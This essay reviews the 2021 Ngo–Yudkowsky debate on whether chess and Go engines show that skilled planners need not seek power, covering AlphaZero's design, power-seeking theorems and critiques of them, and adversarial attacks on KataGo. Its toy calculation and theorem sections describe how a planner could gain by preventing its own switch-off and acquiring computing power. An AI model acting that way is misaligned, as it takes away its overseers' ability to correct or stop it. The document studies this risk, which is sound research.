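# Chess and Go engines as capable planners that do not seek power: the 2021 exchange between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky

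## What Ngo and Yudkowsky said about game engines

A game engine is a program that plays a board game such as chess or Go by evaluating positions and choosing moves. The best engines play far better than any human. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and AlphaGo, from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Neither program, nor any of their successors, has tried to acquire money, extra computers or influence over the people who run it. Researchers who worry about advanced AI disagree about how reassuring this is. The engines may show that a machine can be superb at a hard task and still harmless, or they may be harmless only because they can do nothing but play, which would make them poor evidence about machines that can do more.

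Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the example in September 2021, during a much longer argument about how hard it will be to keep advanced AI under control. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, and expects AI on its present course to kill everyone. Ngo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, was more hopeful. They talked by text on the chat platform Discord, and Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, moderated. MIRI published the logs, barely edited, as the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, along with exchanges between Yudkowsky and several other researchers.

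Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether an AI able to do very hard and very useful work would, by default, also try to take over. Yudkowsky did not rule out a safe and powerful AI, but he thought the first ones people managed to build were unlikely to be safe unless somebody did a great deal of difficult work beforehand. The useful work he had in mind was a "pivotal act", something large enough to stop others from building an AI that destroys the world. He expected three months to two years to pass between the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with something like the breadth of human ability) and the moment when too many people had one, and he thought somebody must perform the pivotal act in that window. He told Ngo that there would be no difficulty if a weak system were enough, since "I can build you a very safe rock." His stock example of a pivotal act was a swarm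 of nanomachines that melts every graphics processor on Earth. He said he did not plan to do this and used it only to convey how much power the job takes.

Yudkowsky uses "consequentialist planner" to mean a system that selects actions by their predicted outcomes. The term is unrelated to the moral theory of consequentialism. When he and Ngo began their discussion on 5 September, Yudkowsky described this structure without using the term. He said that an input goes into a result function, the result goes into a scoring function, and the system searches for an input that scores high. Such a system doesn't need feelings or a sense of self. Yudkowsky would even apply the idea to a malfunctioning time machine whose outputs happen to lead to more paperclips.

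Power-seeking means gaining or keeping resources, options or freedom from interference because they help with some further goal. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that power is useful for very many goals, so capable agents with different goals will tend to seek it. If killing the programmers would lead to more paperclips, a strong enough search for paperclips will find that option, and Yudkowsky thinks the inner details of the search make little difference.

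Chess was a common example of this thesis long before 2021. Computer scientist Steve Omohundro's paper "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) opens with a chess-playing robot and argues that, unless it was designed with special care, it would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody would need to program in this behavior. It would follow from the robot's goal, because being switched off would stop it from winning games and more computing power would help it win more. Omohundro's robot was imaginary, and unlike the engines people actually use, it could take its own off switch into account.

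### The exchange of 8 September

On the first day, Ngo and Yudkowsky talked mostly about mathematics. Ngo thought that a system could become far better than any human at proving theorems without having goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo underestimated how much theorem-proving has in common with other human skills. But he conceded that a machine might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by learning a vast stock of shallow proof patterns through self-play and then searching very deeply.

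Game engines came up on 8 September, just after Ngo had tried to restate Yudkowsky's view. His version was roughly that an AI able to solve very difficult problems will need to search through options in a general and flexible way, and that people will struggle to confine such a search. Yudkowsky objected to "will need to". He said that very little is strictly necessary across all the minds one could design, and that his claim was about what the first AGI is liable to look like. He added his comparison with a program that learns to drive red cars and can therefore drive blue ones. Ngo then observed that people can already build systems that beat humans at quite a few tasks, and that the search inside those systems is not general enough for them even to attempt a takeover. Yudkowsky agreed, answering, "Indubitably and indeed, this is so."

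Yudkowsky granted that such systems exist and agreed that their search is too limited for a takeover attempt. He did not grant that they would remain harmless with a more general search, or that any of the tasks they perform would suffice for a pivotal act.

Ngo then asked which parts of Yudkowsky's model distinguish between "human-level chess players and human-level galaxy-colonisers". He also asked why people should be able to align systems (get them to do what their makers intend) if they surpass us at the first sort of task, but not if they surpass us at the second. Yudkowsky said that this had no very simple answer, but that one aspect was "domain generality which in turn is achieved through novel domain learning." A domain is the set of situations and actions that a system can represent and choose among. Unlike a chess engine, which has one domain, a general system can learn and act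 in many, including ones that nobody built it for.

Yudkowsky's evidence was human evolution, where, as he saw it, hard selection on a narrow criterion produced general intelligence as a by-product. Our ancestors were never selected for flying into space. They kept facing the same test, reproductive success, on the same savannah, and an outside observer would hardly have thought this was producing a creature much more general than a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky suggested that early gains in intelligence, perhaps from something as slight as a preference for neatly chipped handaxes, might have reached a point where outwitting other people became an advantage. That required modelling other minds. People could then use the same ability to examine their own thinking, which let them put that thinking to many new uses.

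Decades of hard optimisation for winning chess games produced only better play, not generality. That does not refute Yudkowsky, who never said that every narrow task produces generality, but he still has to explain which ones do. Ngo's questions led to a related case, a machine that designs nanotechnology without also becoming superhuman at manipulating people. Yudkowsky answered, "Perhaps, but not by default." He doubted that he could explain how he knew this, though he went on to try at some length.

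Yudkowsky also raised a possibility that could have helped Ngo, that a machine might build nanotechnology the way a beaver builds dams, with a bundle of specialised talents and no general ability to learn. He noted that animals fail to do many things that would serve them well, such as smelting iron to make claws, which suggests that specialised talents are limited in what they can achieve. But he used chess to show that the failures of animals are an unreliable guide to what AI can do. Machines play chess although no animal does, and he expected that existing programs would crush even an animal that had evolved to play it, because chips run faster than neurons and calculate exactly. Ngo added that a less general AI may have people around to fill in the gaps, an advantage that evolving animals lacked.

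Yudkowsky asked readers of the logs not to present any one of his replies as his main argument, because what he says depends on what the other person doubts. When Ngo's summary of this session called consequentialism "the core concept" that people fail to grasp, Yudkowsky changed "the" to "a". Domain generality is likewise one reply he gave when Ngo asked about chess players, rather than his main argument.

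### Ngo's list of solved challenges

Ngo had mostly asked about Yudkowsky's views until 25 September, when he circulated a document setting out his own. It began with game engines. Ngo wrote that a number of "grand challenges" in AI had been solved by systems far less general than people had expected the tasks to require. Chess was once considered the pinnacle of human reasoning, but the algorithm that solved it is "essentially useless for real-world tasks". Go took more flexible learning methods, yet the programs that beat humans at it were nowhere near generalising to anything else. He said the same of the video games StarCraft and DOTA, and of protein folding, which involves predicting a protein's shape. He thought it plausible that AI would soon pass many versions of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, while still being a long way from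 AGI.

Ngo expected the trend to last until AI was superhuman at theorem-proving, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of scientific research. He supposed that Yudkowsky disagreed, but Yudkowsky wrote in the margin that he disagreed only in part. Yudkowsky was "pretty fine" with the idea of a machine proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, before the world ends, but not with the idea of one designing nanomachinery that protein-built factories could assemble. He wrote that these are different orders of problem and that only the second offers a path to a pivotal act. He also accepted that a machine could pass restricted versions of the Turing test before the world ends, but he expected an unrestricted pass only afterward.

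So the two forecasts overlapped a good deal, but Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about where the run of narrow successes would stop. Ngo gave reasons for thinking it would continue, and one of them concerned training. Ngo claimed that if an AI had learned only to answer questions, and did so at human level, getting it to match humans at other real-world tasks would be more like teaching science to chimpanzees than like teaching an adult human a new subject, because its intelligence, however general, had never had practice in influencing the world. Beth Barnes, another researcher who commented on the draft, was unconvinced, because predicting the world and influencing it seemed to Barnes much closer to each other than surviving among chimpanzees is to doing science.

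Ngo also separated two kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. One kind rewards a system for doing well on bounded tasks, and the other for achieving long-term goals in rich environments. Most of his probability of catastrophe came from the second. Yudkowsky said he could agree with one reading of the claim about bounded tasks, but that all the safety would come from the boundedness and little or none from the human feedback Ngo wanted to add. A game of chess is about as bounded as a task can be, so the engines are consistent with both men's views on this point.

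In the closing paragraphs, Ngo said he now considered the risk from AI higher than he had before the debate, mainly because the government action he had hoped for looked harder to bring about. He had found Yudkowsky's arguments about consequentialism less convincing than he expected.

Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to Go in a later session. Ngo suggested that the sensible rule would have been to look for the most similar task already solved, conclude that Go is like chess, and expect a fairly shallow method to work. Yudkowsky answered that the chess techniques had already failed at Go and that solving it took new ones. He allowed that AlphaGo probably thought in a "legitimately deeper way than Deep Blue", though not as much deeper as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had thought Go would require. Ngo then predicted that mathematics would turn out to be like Go and that shallow methods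 would work there too, though they would be new ones. Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics seems shallower than science, but noted that, as of 2021, AI had mastered Go and not mathematics.

Ngo admitted that his rule about Go was hindsight. Yudkowsky said on 14 September that in 2014 he could in principle have worked out that a program would beat top Go players within two years, but that he had not done so. If it is that hard to judge how much thought a task needs, even for a game with fully known rules, then both Ngo's extrapolation and Yudkowsky's confidence about nanotechnology are weaker.

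### Who brought up AlphaZero

In these passages, Ngo stressed how little game engines can do outside their games. He did not present AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, as a strong consequentialist planner that does not seek power, though people often summarise the debate that way. People also say Yudkowsky replied that more general systems would differ, which is close to what he said. On 14 September the two spent much of a session on whether consequentialism is a useful concept for predicting what AI will do. That would have been the natural place for an example like AlphaZero, but Ngo did not mention a game engine. He complained that the theory behind the concept had no record of successful advance predictions.

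Yudkowsky was the one who kept bringing up DeepMind's game programs. On 5 September he said that a machine mathematician would need "some Alpha-Zero-like outer framework" to give its search a direction. The same day he mentioned MuZero, a successor that learns the rules of its games. An operator can increase MuZero's search depth but can't do the same with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Partly for this reason, Yudkowsky doubted that the first AGI would look like GPT-3. He expected the lethal system to have a dial that makes it more dangerous. The common summary may come partly from Soares, who guessed on 12 September that Ngo saw progress "from AlphaGo to GPT to AlphaFold" as grounds for hope. But even in that guess, the programs are encouraging because they get results without strong planning.

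Ngo came closest to the argument that the summary attributes to him when he described a system unrelated to games. The system receives a hypothetical situation and a goal, and writes a plan that would work in that situation. On 10 September, he wrote that such a system does consequentialist reasoning without being a consequentialist, because it does not use its skill to choose actions that achieve goals of its own. One could say something similar of a chess engine. Yudkowsky thought the hypothetical planner would be somewhat less dangerous than an ordinary one but close to it in design, because giving it the actual world as its hypothetical situation would turn it into the dangerous kind without any internal change. This reply does not apply directly to chess engines, because nobody can represent the actual world as a chess position.

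The two arguments need different answers. If an engine were a strong planner in Yudkowsky's sense and still sought no power, it would be a counterexample to the claim that strong planners seek power. A critic would have to dispute how strong its planning is or how much its narrowness explains its lack of power-seeking. Ngo's own argument is an extrapolation. Tasks that seemed to require general intelligence have repeatedly turned out not to, so the same may be true of others. A critic of this argument has to name a task that will require general intelligence, as Yudkowsky did with nanotechnology.

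In November, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, asked Yudkowsky for a concrete story of disaster. Yudkowsky began by supposing that something much like MuZero scaled up. Shah asked what domain it would work in and what data it would learn from. Yudkowsky proposed every video game, all available text and images, computer-generated puzzles, and physical tasks with robots and webcams, and he acknowledged that the system was by then drifting away from MuZero's design.

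## How an AlphaZero-type engine plans, and why its search stays on the board

AlphaZero fits Yudkowsky's description of a consequentialist planner fairly well. It looks ahead to the positions its moves could lead to, scores them, and plays the move that comes out best. DeepMind published the design in enough detail for anyone to check what this search can and can't reach.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

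AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search, which explores the positions that possible sequences of moves lead to. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the network as a function, (p, v) = f(s). The input s is a board position. The output p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and v is a number that estimates how the game will end, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win.

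The probabilities are first guesses about which moves are worth examining, and the search checks them. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position the search has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to a running average for every move along the line, reversing the sign at each turn because what is good for one player is bad for the other. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move.

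At every position on the way down, the program follows the move with the largest value of

Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the average value the search has found for the move so far, P is the probability the network assigns to it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The total visits are the sum of N over all the moves in that position, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The second term is a bonus for moves that have a high probability but few visits.

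Suppose c is 1.5 and a position offers two moves. Move A has P = 0.6, Q = 0.50 and 30 visits, while move B has P = 0.3, Q = 0.55 and 10 visits. With 40 visits in total, A scores about 0.50 + 0.18 = 0.68, and B scores about 0.55 + 0.26 = 0.81. The program therefore explores B, although the network assigned A twice the probability. If that simulation reaches a forced loss, worth −1, B's average drops to about 0.41 and its score to about 0.65, so the next simulation goes back to A. If B's average stays at 0.55 instead, B gets ten more visits before A's score overtakes it.

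When the simulations run out, the program plays the move it has visited most. In training it picks moves in proportion to their visits, which keeps the games varied. Stockfish, the strongest conventional engine of the time, instead assumed the best reply at every turn and discarded lines that could not affect the result, which let it examine about 70 million positions a second. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 and relied on its network to pick out the lines worth following.

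### Training and results

AlphaZero's network starts out with random settings and learns only from games against itself. After each game the program compares the network's outputs with what happened and adjusts the settings, θ, to reduce a loss:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + k‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result, so the first term is large when the network misjudged who would win. The symbol π stands for the share of the search's visits that each move received, and the second term is smallest when the network's probabilities match those shares. The last term, with a small constant k, discourages extreme settings. Because the search usually improves on the network's first guesses, training the network to imitate the search gives the next search a better starting point. The result of each game is the only outside information about success, and nothing in the loss rewards the program for capturing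 a queen or continuing to run.

DeepMind trained the chess version for nine hours on 44 million games, using 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate the games and 64 more to train the network. It passed the chess engine Stockfish after about four hours. In a match of 100 games at one minute a move, AlphaZero won 28 (25 with white and three with black), drew 72 and lost none. The match does not show how the two programs would compare on equal hardware, since AlphaZero ran on four of Google's chips and Stockfish on ordinary processors. But Stockfish was far stronger than any human, so AlphaZero was clearly a highly skilled player. AlphaZero also beat the shogi program Elmo by 90 wins to 8, with two draws.

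The algorithm is more general than any player it produces. Silver and colleagues used almost identical settings for chess, shogi and Go, but they trained a separate network for each game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### Seeking advantage inside the game

AlphaZero does pursue things that help it win. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tried to predict the network's value estimates from human chess concepts at many stages of training. Early on, the estimates depended mainly on material, meaning the number and worth of each side's pieces. King safety and mobility (roughly, how freely the pieces can move) became important later. A second training run developed in much the same way.

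AlphaZero learned to value material, mobility and king safety from wins, draws and losses, whereas Stockfish's programmers had written them into its scoring by hand. McGrath and colleagues caution that their method finds correlations and cannot show that the network uses a concept to reach its estimate. Still, the result is close to what instrumental convergence would predict on a chessboard, because more pieces and more available moves help in many positions, and an exposed king can lead to an early loss.

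Instrumental convergence, however, is a claim about many final goals, and the engine has only one. Even on the board, some goals would reverse the pattern. In giveaway chess, where the first player to lose all their pieces wins, a good engine would get rid of its material as fast as it could.

### What is missing from the engine's domain

The chess network receives 119 grids of eight by eight squares. Most record where each type of piece stands now and where it stood in the previous seven positions. The rest record repeated positions, whose turn it is, the move count, castling rights, and how long the game has gone without progress. The output covers 4,672 moves, each taking a piece from one square to another, and the program sets the probability of illegal moves to zero. During the search, the rules of chess determine the position that follows each move, so every line the program considers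 consists of chess positions.

AlphaZero's search therefore has no position that represents the machine being switched off and no move that would make switching it off harder. The program resigned in the matches when its estimated chance of winning fell to 5%, but DeepMind's engineers set that rule, and resigning is not one of the 4,672 moves.

The domain also excludes the hardware AlphaZero runs on. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero plays better when it has longer to think, so more computing power would help it win, but no move can obtain any. The search uses the same network to choose moves for both sides, and that network has no information about who the opponent is, or whether they are tired or could be distracted. Every line of play ends when the current game does, so AlphaZero cannot lose one game on purpose to gain something in a later one.

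*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, makes a similar point against Omohundro's chess robot. It argues that people write the algorithm and define the space it searches, which for a chess program is the game of chess. This is a good reply if the robot is an ordinary chess program with a faster processor, but a weaker one to Omohundro's actual example, in which the robot's options extend beyond the board.

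### The same planner with more to choose from

A toy calculation shows what changes when the domain grows. Suppose a program chooses whatever gives it the highest chance of winning, and its best play wins 70% of the games it finishes. In 10% of games, somebody switches it off before the end, whether or not it is winning, and the game counts as a loss. If the program just plays, it wins 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of its games.

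Now suppose the program can take two more actions, both certain to work and without drawbacks. Preventing the switch-off raises its chance of winning to 70%. With more computing power, acquired before the game, it would win 80% of the time if left on, or 72% (0.9 × 0.8) with the risk of switch-off included. Doing both gives 80%. The program's goal and its way of choosing haven't changed, but its best option is now to resist switch-off and gather resources.

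The result depends heavily on how the designers score the outcomes. The table gives the program's score under three rules.

| What the program does | Switch-off counts as a loss | Same, with a penalty of 0.2 for doing both | Interrupted games unscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only plays | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Prevents switch-off | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Gets more computing power | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
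| Does both | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The penalty makes doing both worse than simply playing. But because it applies only to the combination, the program would still do best by getting more computing power and leaving the off-switch alone. A penalty of 0.2 on each action would remove that motive too, because the actions would then score 0.50 and 0.52 when taken separately. The designers would, however, have to think of every such action in advance or find a penalty that covers them all. Alex Turner, a graduate student at Oregon State University when he discussed his research on the podcast AXRP (2021), has worked on a general penalty called attainable utility preservation. It penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals, so it could apply to an unforeseen attempt to get more computing power.

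Leaving interrupted games unscored removes the gain from preventing switch-off, because an interruption no longer lowers the program's score. The program would still have a motive to get more computing power. It could also gain a motive to get itself switched off whenever it was losing, if it were able to, because that would raise its share of wins among the games that counted.

Real actions also have downsides. If acquiring the computing power carried more than a 12.5% risk of forfeiting the game, and switch-off again counted as a loss, the program would do better by just playing than by acquiring only the computing power. So a larger domain makes power-seeking possible, but whether it helps the program depends on the scoring, the downsides and the chances of success.

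### The power-seeking theorems

The toy program has one goal, and its payoffs are made up. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tries to prove a result about goals in general. It models the world as a Markov decision process, a set of states with actions that move an agent between them. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. The discount rate γ sets how much later rewards count.

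They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions, of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck forever in one state gets 1/2 on average. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, it gets 2/3 on average, so its power is greater.

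Turner and colleagues then ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions. They take a reward function and reassign its rewards among the states in every possible arrangement. Under certain conditions, if one action leads to everything another does (or an equivalent copy) and more, it is optimal in at least as many arrangements. They prove that, for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, most arrangements make it optimal to avoid any particular state the agent can never leave. Since researchers often represent shutdown as such a state, optimal agents will tend to avoid shutdown.

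One of their examples is a Pac-Man position where going left means death and going elsewhere keeps thousands of other outcomes within reach. Most ways of assigning rewards to the states therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the usual score. But Pac-Man's survival gives the program power only inside the maze, because power in this theory is always relative to an environment. If the environment is a chess game, the theory can describe the value of keeping options open on the board, but it doesn't cover the computer's off-switch. It applies to the switch once the switch is added to the environment, as in the toy calculation.

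The theorems are also limited, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Trained systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. Seeking power is also not always optimal. In one small environment from the paper, an action that leads to more power (3/4 versus 2/3) is optimal for only a third of reward functions. Turner and colleagues state that they have not proved that superintelligent agents would seek power.

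The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems do little to support fears of catastrophe. His first objection, which he calls "premise shifting", is that the theorems concern avoiding shutdown. That would help explain why people might fail to stop an agent that already intends to disempower them, but the argument for catastrophe needs a reason to think the agent would intend this. An agent could have power in Turner's sense and use it to save whales or drink green tea.

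Thorstad next imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Defenders could accept this, but then adding a Dreamland would be an easy fix for the danger. They could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but that would give up the counting argument that made shutdown look unattractive.

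This is a strong objection to counting reward functions, but it does not affect the toy calculation. A program that values only winning at chess gains nothing from Dreamland, however large it is, and would still prefer to keep playing.

Thorstad's last objection is that rearranging rewards reveals little about what a particular agent will do. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one. AlphaZero supports this to some extent, since its designers rewarded winning and got a program that plays to win. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but think it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. The toy program illustrates their worry, because its designers' original reward looks sensible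 but still makes it worthwhile for the program to prevent switch-off.

### Whether power is useful and whether an agent pursues it

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow separates two claims that people often conflate when discussing instrumental convergence: that power would be useful for most goals, and that capable agents will pursue it. Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail anyway. To predict what an agent will do, we need to know its alternatives and what it would have to give up for each.

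Gallow also asks what a perfectly rational agent would choose if its desires were picked at random. He finds some bias towards options that leave more choices open later, but none towards survival or resources as such. That result doesn't apply to the toy program, whose desire is known and which loses nothing by taking extra actions. But it is a reason not to assume that every real agent faces choices like the program's.

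Thorstad draws the same distinction and adds a much stronger claim, that many agents would pursue so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Someone can want a salary without being willing to rob a bank, let alone rule the world. The toy program would take any amount of power that improved its chances, but only because the calculation gives it no values besides winning.

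AlphaZero tests only the broadest form of the second claim, that capable agents will pursue power. More computing power would help the engine win, yet it never tries to get any, so great skill at a task does not by itself make a system pursue everything that would help with the task. AlphaZero does pursue material and mobility, which are both useful and available on the board. Its behavior does not show how an equally skilled system would act if its options included getting more computing power or stopping people from switching it off.

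## How far the example reaches beyond board games

Nobody in this debate expects a chess program to take over the world, but people disagree about why it won't, and each explanation leads to a different forecast for harder tasks. Yudkowsky points to the narrow domain. He thinks the danger comes from training systems on hard real-world problems, because such training tends to produce general methods. Soares adds that engines rely on shallow patterns, which suggests that a system could deal with the real world and stay fairly safe until its plans became much deeper. Others think engines have no goals at all. If so, skill alone might never be dangerous, and the risk would depend on which kinds of training produce goals.

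### Red cars and blue cars

In his September 2021 discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky repeatedly used the example of a system trained to drive red cars but never blue ones. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network by small corrections, will have found methods for driving red cars that are almost exactly what blue cars need. It makes sense to ask for a system that could drive blue cars but refuses to. Yudkowsky thought a system that drove red cars well but was unable to drive blue ones was possible in principle, but that ordinary training was very unlikely to find it first.

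He meant this to apply to science. A scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and think up experiments that would tell them apart, which means searching for actions with particular consequences. An AI could do this without ever trying to seize power, just as the driver may never meet a blue car. But it would still be able to search for ways to seize power if anything directed it to.

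The analogy doesn't establish which tasks are as similar as driving red cars and driving blue cars, though chess and world conquest clearly aren't. Yudkowsky expected hard real-world tasks to be more alike because he thought they break down into many subproblems, and that a training process will usually find one set of overlapping methods for all of them before it finds a separate solution to each. As evidence, he noted that humans design cars without a "Car Design Cortex". He also said that GPT-3 had generalised more, with a simpler design, than even he had argued for in an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson.

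Ngo took GPT-3 as some evidence that reasoning doesn't have to come with goal-seeking, because it could do a fair amount of reasoning while hardly pursuing anything. He also suspected that people lump abilities together when they don't know how each one works. Yudkowsky agreed that this happens, and said that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would expect any creature that can see to hear as well.

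Yudkowsky described a possible system that would do more than analyse other people's data but less than science in full. It would reason about cause and effect in "only this one preprogrammed domain which you didn't learn in a general way". That description fits a chess engine well. He complained that he couldn't think of a pivotal act for restricted systems of this sort, but he did not say that this one would be dangerous.

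Ngo hoped that training could impose similar limits on more capable systems. An agent trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days might lose track of what it was doing after a week, because training had never rewarded it for remembering longer. Yudkowsky answered with Transformer-XL, a language model that he recalled had trained with an attention window of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then worked with about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by a tenfold increase but said a hundredfold one would surprise him a little.

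This is an important difference from AlphaZero, whose programmers fixed a list of moves that training cannot add to. The good record of game engines is therefore evidence that hard-coded limits hold, but it provides very little evidence about whether learned limits do.

### Handaxes and nuclear power

Yudkowsky had used human evolution as evidence that narrow selection can produce broad ability. In his view, a creature that learns to make stone tools in a very general way by default acquires skills closely related to those it would need to conquer the world.

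Ngo proposed estimating the danger by comparing how much extra reward an AI trained to design nanomachines would get from starting to model humans with how much it would get from becoming a better engineer. If better engineering would bring far more reward, training should mostly produce engineering skill. Yudkowsky replied that human abilities did not arise this way. Evolution selected for toolmaking and scheming against rivals, not for running nuclear power plants, yet the same genes later turned out to enable people to build reactors.

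Ngo thought this depended on a peculiarity of biology. A genome is too small to pass on what the parents know, so every child has to learn about the world from scratch, and evolution favours brains that can learn almost anything, whereas a neural network keeps what it learned earlier in training. Three days before, Yudkowsky had accepted that this limit helps explain why humans generalise so well, but he did not agree that AI would be safe without it.

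In his document of 25 September, Ngo also offered a different history of human intelligence. He doubted that the way brains work had changed in any major way since humans and chimpanzees diverged, because their brains are so alike and the split was so recent. On his account, humans have bigger brains, some small adaptations that make infants attend to language and copy others, and a rich culture to grow up in. Chimpanzees may have a good deal of general intelligence that evolution did not adapt for technology. AI systems learn from human culture from the start, so on this account they will not make a similar leap.

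Carl Shulman, another researcher who commented on the draft, noted that sudden gains could also come from small reductions in the error rate of each step, which can make long chains of reasoning far more reliable. With a 1% chance of error per step, a chain of 100 steps is correct about 37% of the time, and with a 0.1% chance, about 90% of the time. Such gains would not require culture or a genetic bottleneck.

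Both histories fit the one case we can observe. They also fit the fact that game engines have not become general, because understanding people or physics would not help a program play better chess, however capable it became.

### A planner for hypothetical cases

Yudkowsky objected that Ngo's planner for imaginary situations would become dangerous once somebody gave it the real situation. He also doubted that training would produce such a planner. Natural selection rewarded reproductive fitness but did not produce animals that explicitly aim at it, and training on hypothetical cases might similarly fail to produce a system that cares only about hypothetical cases. Even if training succeeded, a plan that would kill the operators in the imaginary situation might also kill them in the real one.

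Soares said many readers would still see a difference between describing a plan and carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed that the two differ, but said the planner was "one line of outer shell command away" from acting on its plans.

Ngo then imagined a planner that may give only short, general descriptions. Yudkowsky pointed out that he could already write a perfectly safe program of that kind, one that prints an instruction telling Ngo to save the world. Somebody or something must do hard work to find a short plan worth having, and Yudkowsky thought the danger lay in that work.

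Shah was more hopeful. In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, the last log of the series, he argued that a written plan can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for the people following it to realise where it leads. If humans carry out the plans, a system must therefore be more intelligent before it becomes dangerous, and Shah saw a fair chance that a system below that level could make a pivotal act possible. Yudkowsky compared asking for safely weak systems that do world-saving work to asking for "nonwet water".

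Chess players already use engines as hypothetical planners. They enter a position, read the suggested line and decide for themselves what to play. Few of them could explain why the line works, but relying on it is safe because a bad line can only lose them the game. Shah's safeguard has to work for plans that people can't follow and that can hurt them.

### Are game engines shallow?

Soares wrote on 12 September that GPT and AlphaZero "aren't destroying the world yet" for several reasons, including shallowness. He compared a deep plan to a laser, in which every part pushes the same way and the beam corrects itself when something disturbs it. He expected a "phase shift" once AI could make such plans, though he admitted that GPT had surprised him by how much shallow patterns could do.

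Shah expected the heuristics to become less shallow gradually. Ngo also saw a continuous spectrum from shallow to deep, because he thought a system that memorises more patterns eventually has to start learning what they have in common. He conceded that he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models appeared. Yudkowsky accepted the point about memorisation but doubted that systems built like GPT could reach human depth that way.

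Shallowness can explain something only if there is a way to test for it. On 5 September, Yudkowsky suggested giving the system an example slightly outside its training data and seeing whether it fails.

Superhuman Go programs do fail in this way. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents solely to beat KataGo, a leading open-source program. They won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings, yet were weak enough at Go that amateurs could beat them. Their most effective strategy was to let KataGo build a ring of stones and then surround the ring, which KataGo wrongly treated as safe until it was too late. Human players learned to do the same without a computer's help. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three defences, including training on such positions and using a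 different type of network, but newly trained opponents defeated all three.

Chess networks look further ahead than the word "shallow" suggests. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues examined Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, with its tree search switched off. In positions with a single best line, a simple probe of the network's internal activity could identify the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. When the researchers altered that activity, changes at squares that mattered later in the line had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of move. Diogo Cruz reported in 2025 that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though the distance varies greatly with the position.

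Another network plays very well with no explicit search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), trained a model with 270 million parameters on 10 million games in which Stockfish had scored the possible moves. The model scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess. But Stockfish searched extensively to produce its scores, so the model learned from the results of that search. Yudkowsky similarly said that a cat's reflexes may involve no search of their own, but they all help it catch the mouse because earlier successes and failures shaped them.

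A program can look ahead, beat the best human players and still have blind spots that an amateur can exploit. But these blind spots don't seem to keep anyone safe. If someone fixed them all, KataGo would still only place stones on a board. Shallowness better explains why language models like GPT-3 were harmless, since they could describe plans for the real world but could not produce ones that worked.

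### Do game engines have goals?

The blog post *Chess bots do not have goals* objects to describing engines as "trying to win", particularly in a passage of MIRI's essay "The Problem". After training, a chess program gets no reward for winning. It does not protest when its opponent makes an illegal move, set traps for weaker players or look for more games to win. The post's author grants that the program optimises something like winning among legal moves, but argues that many goals would produce the same moves, that only a few of them would look like a desire to win in the real world, and that nothing in training favours those few.

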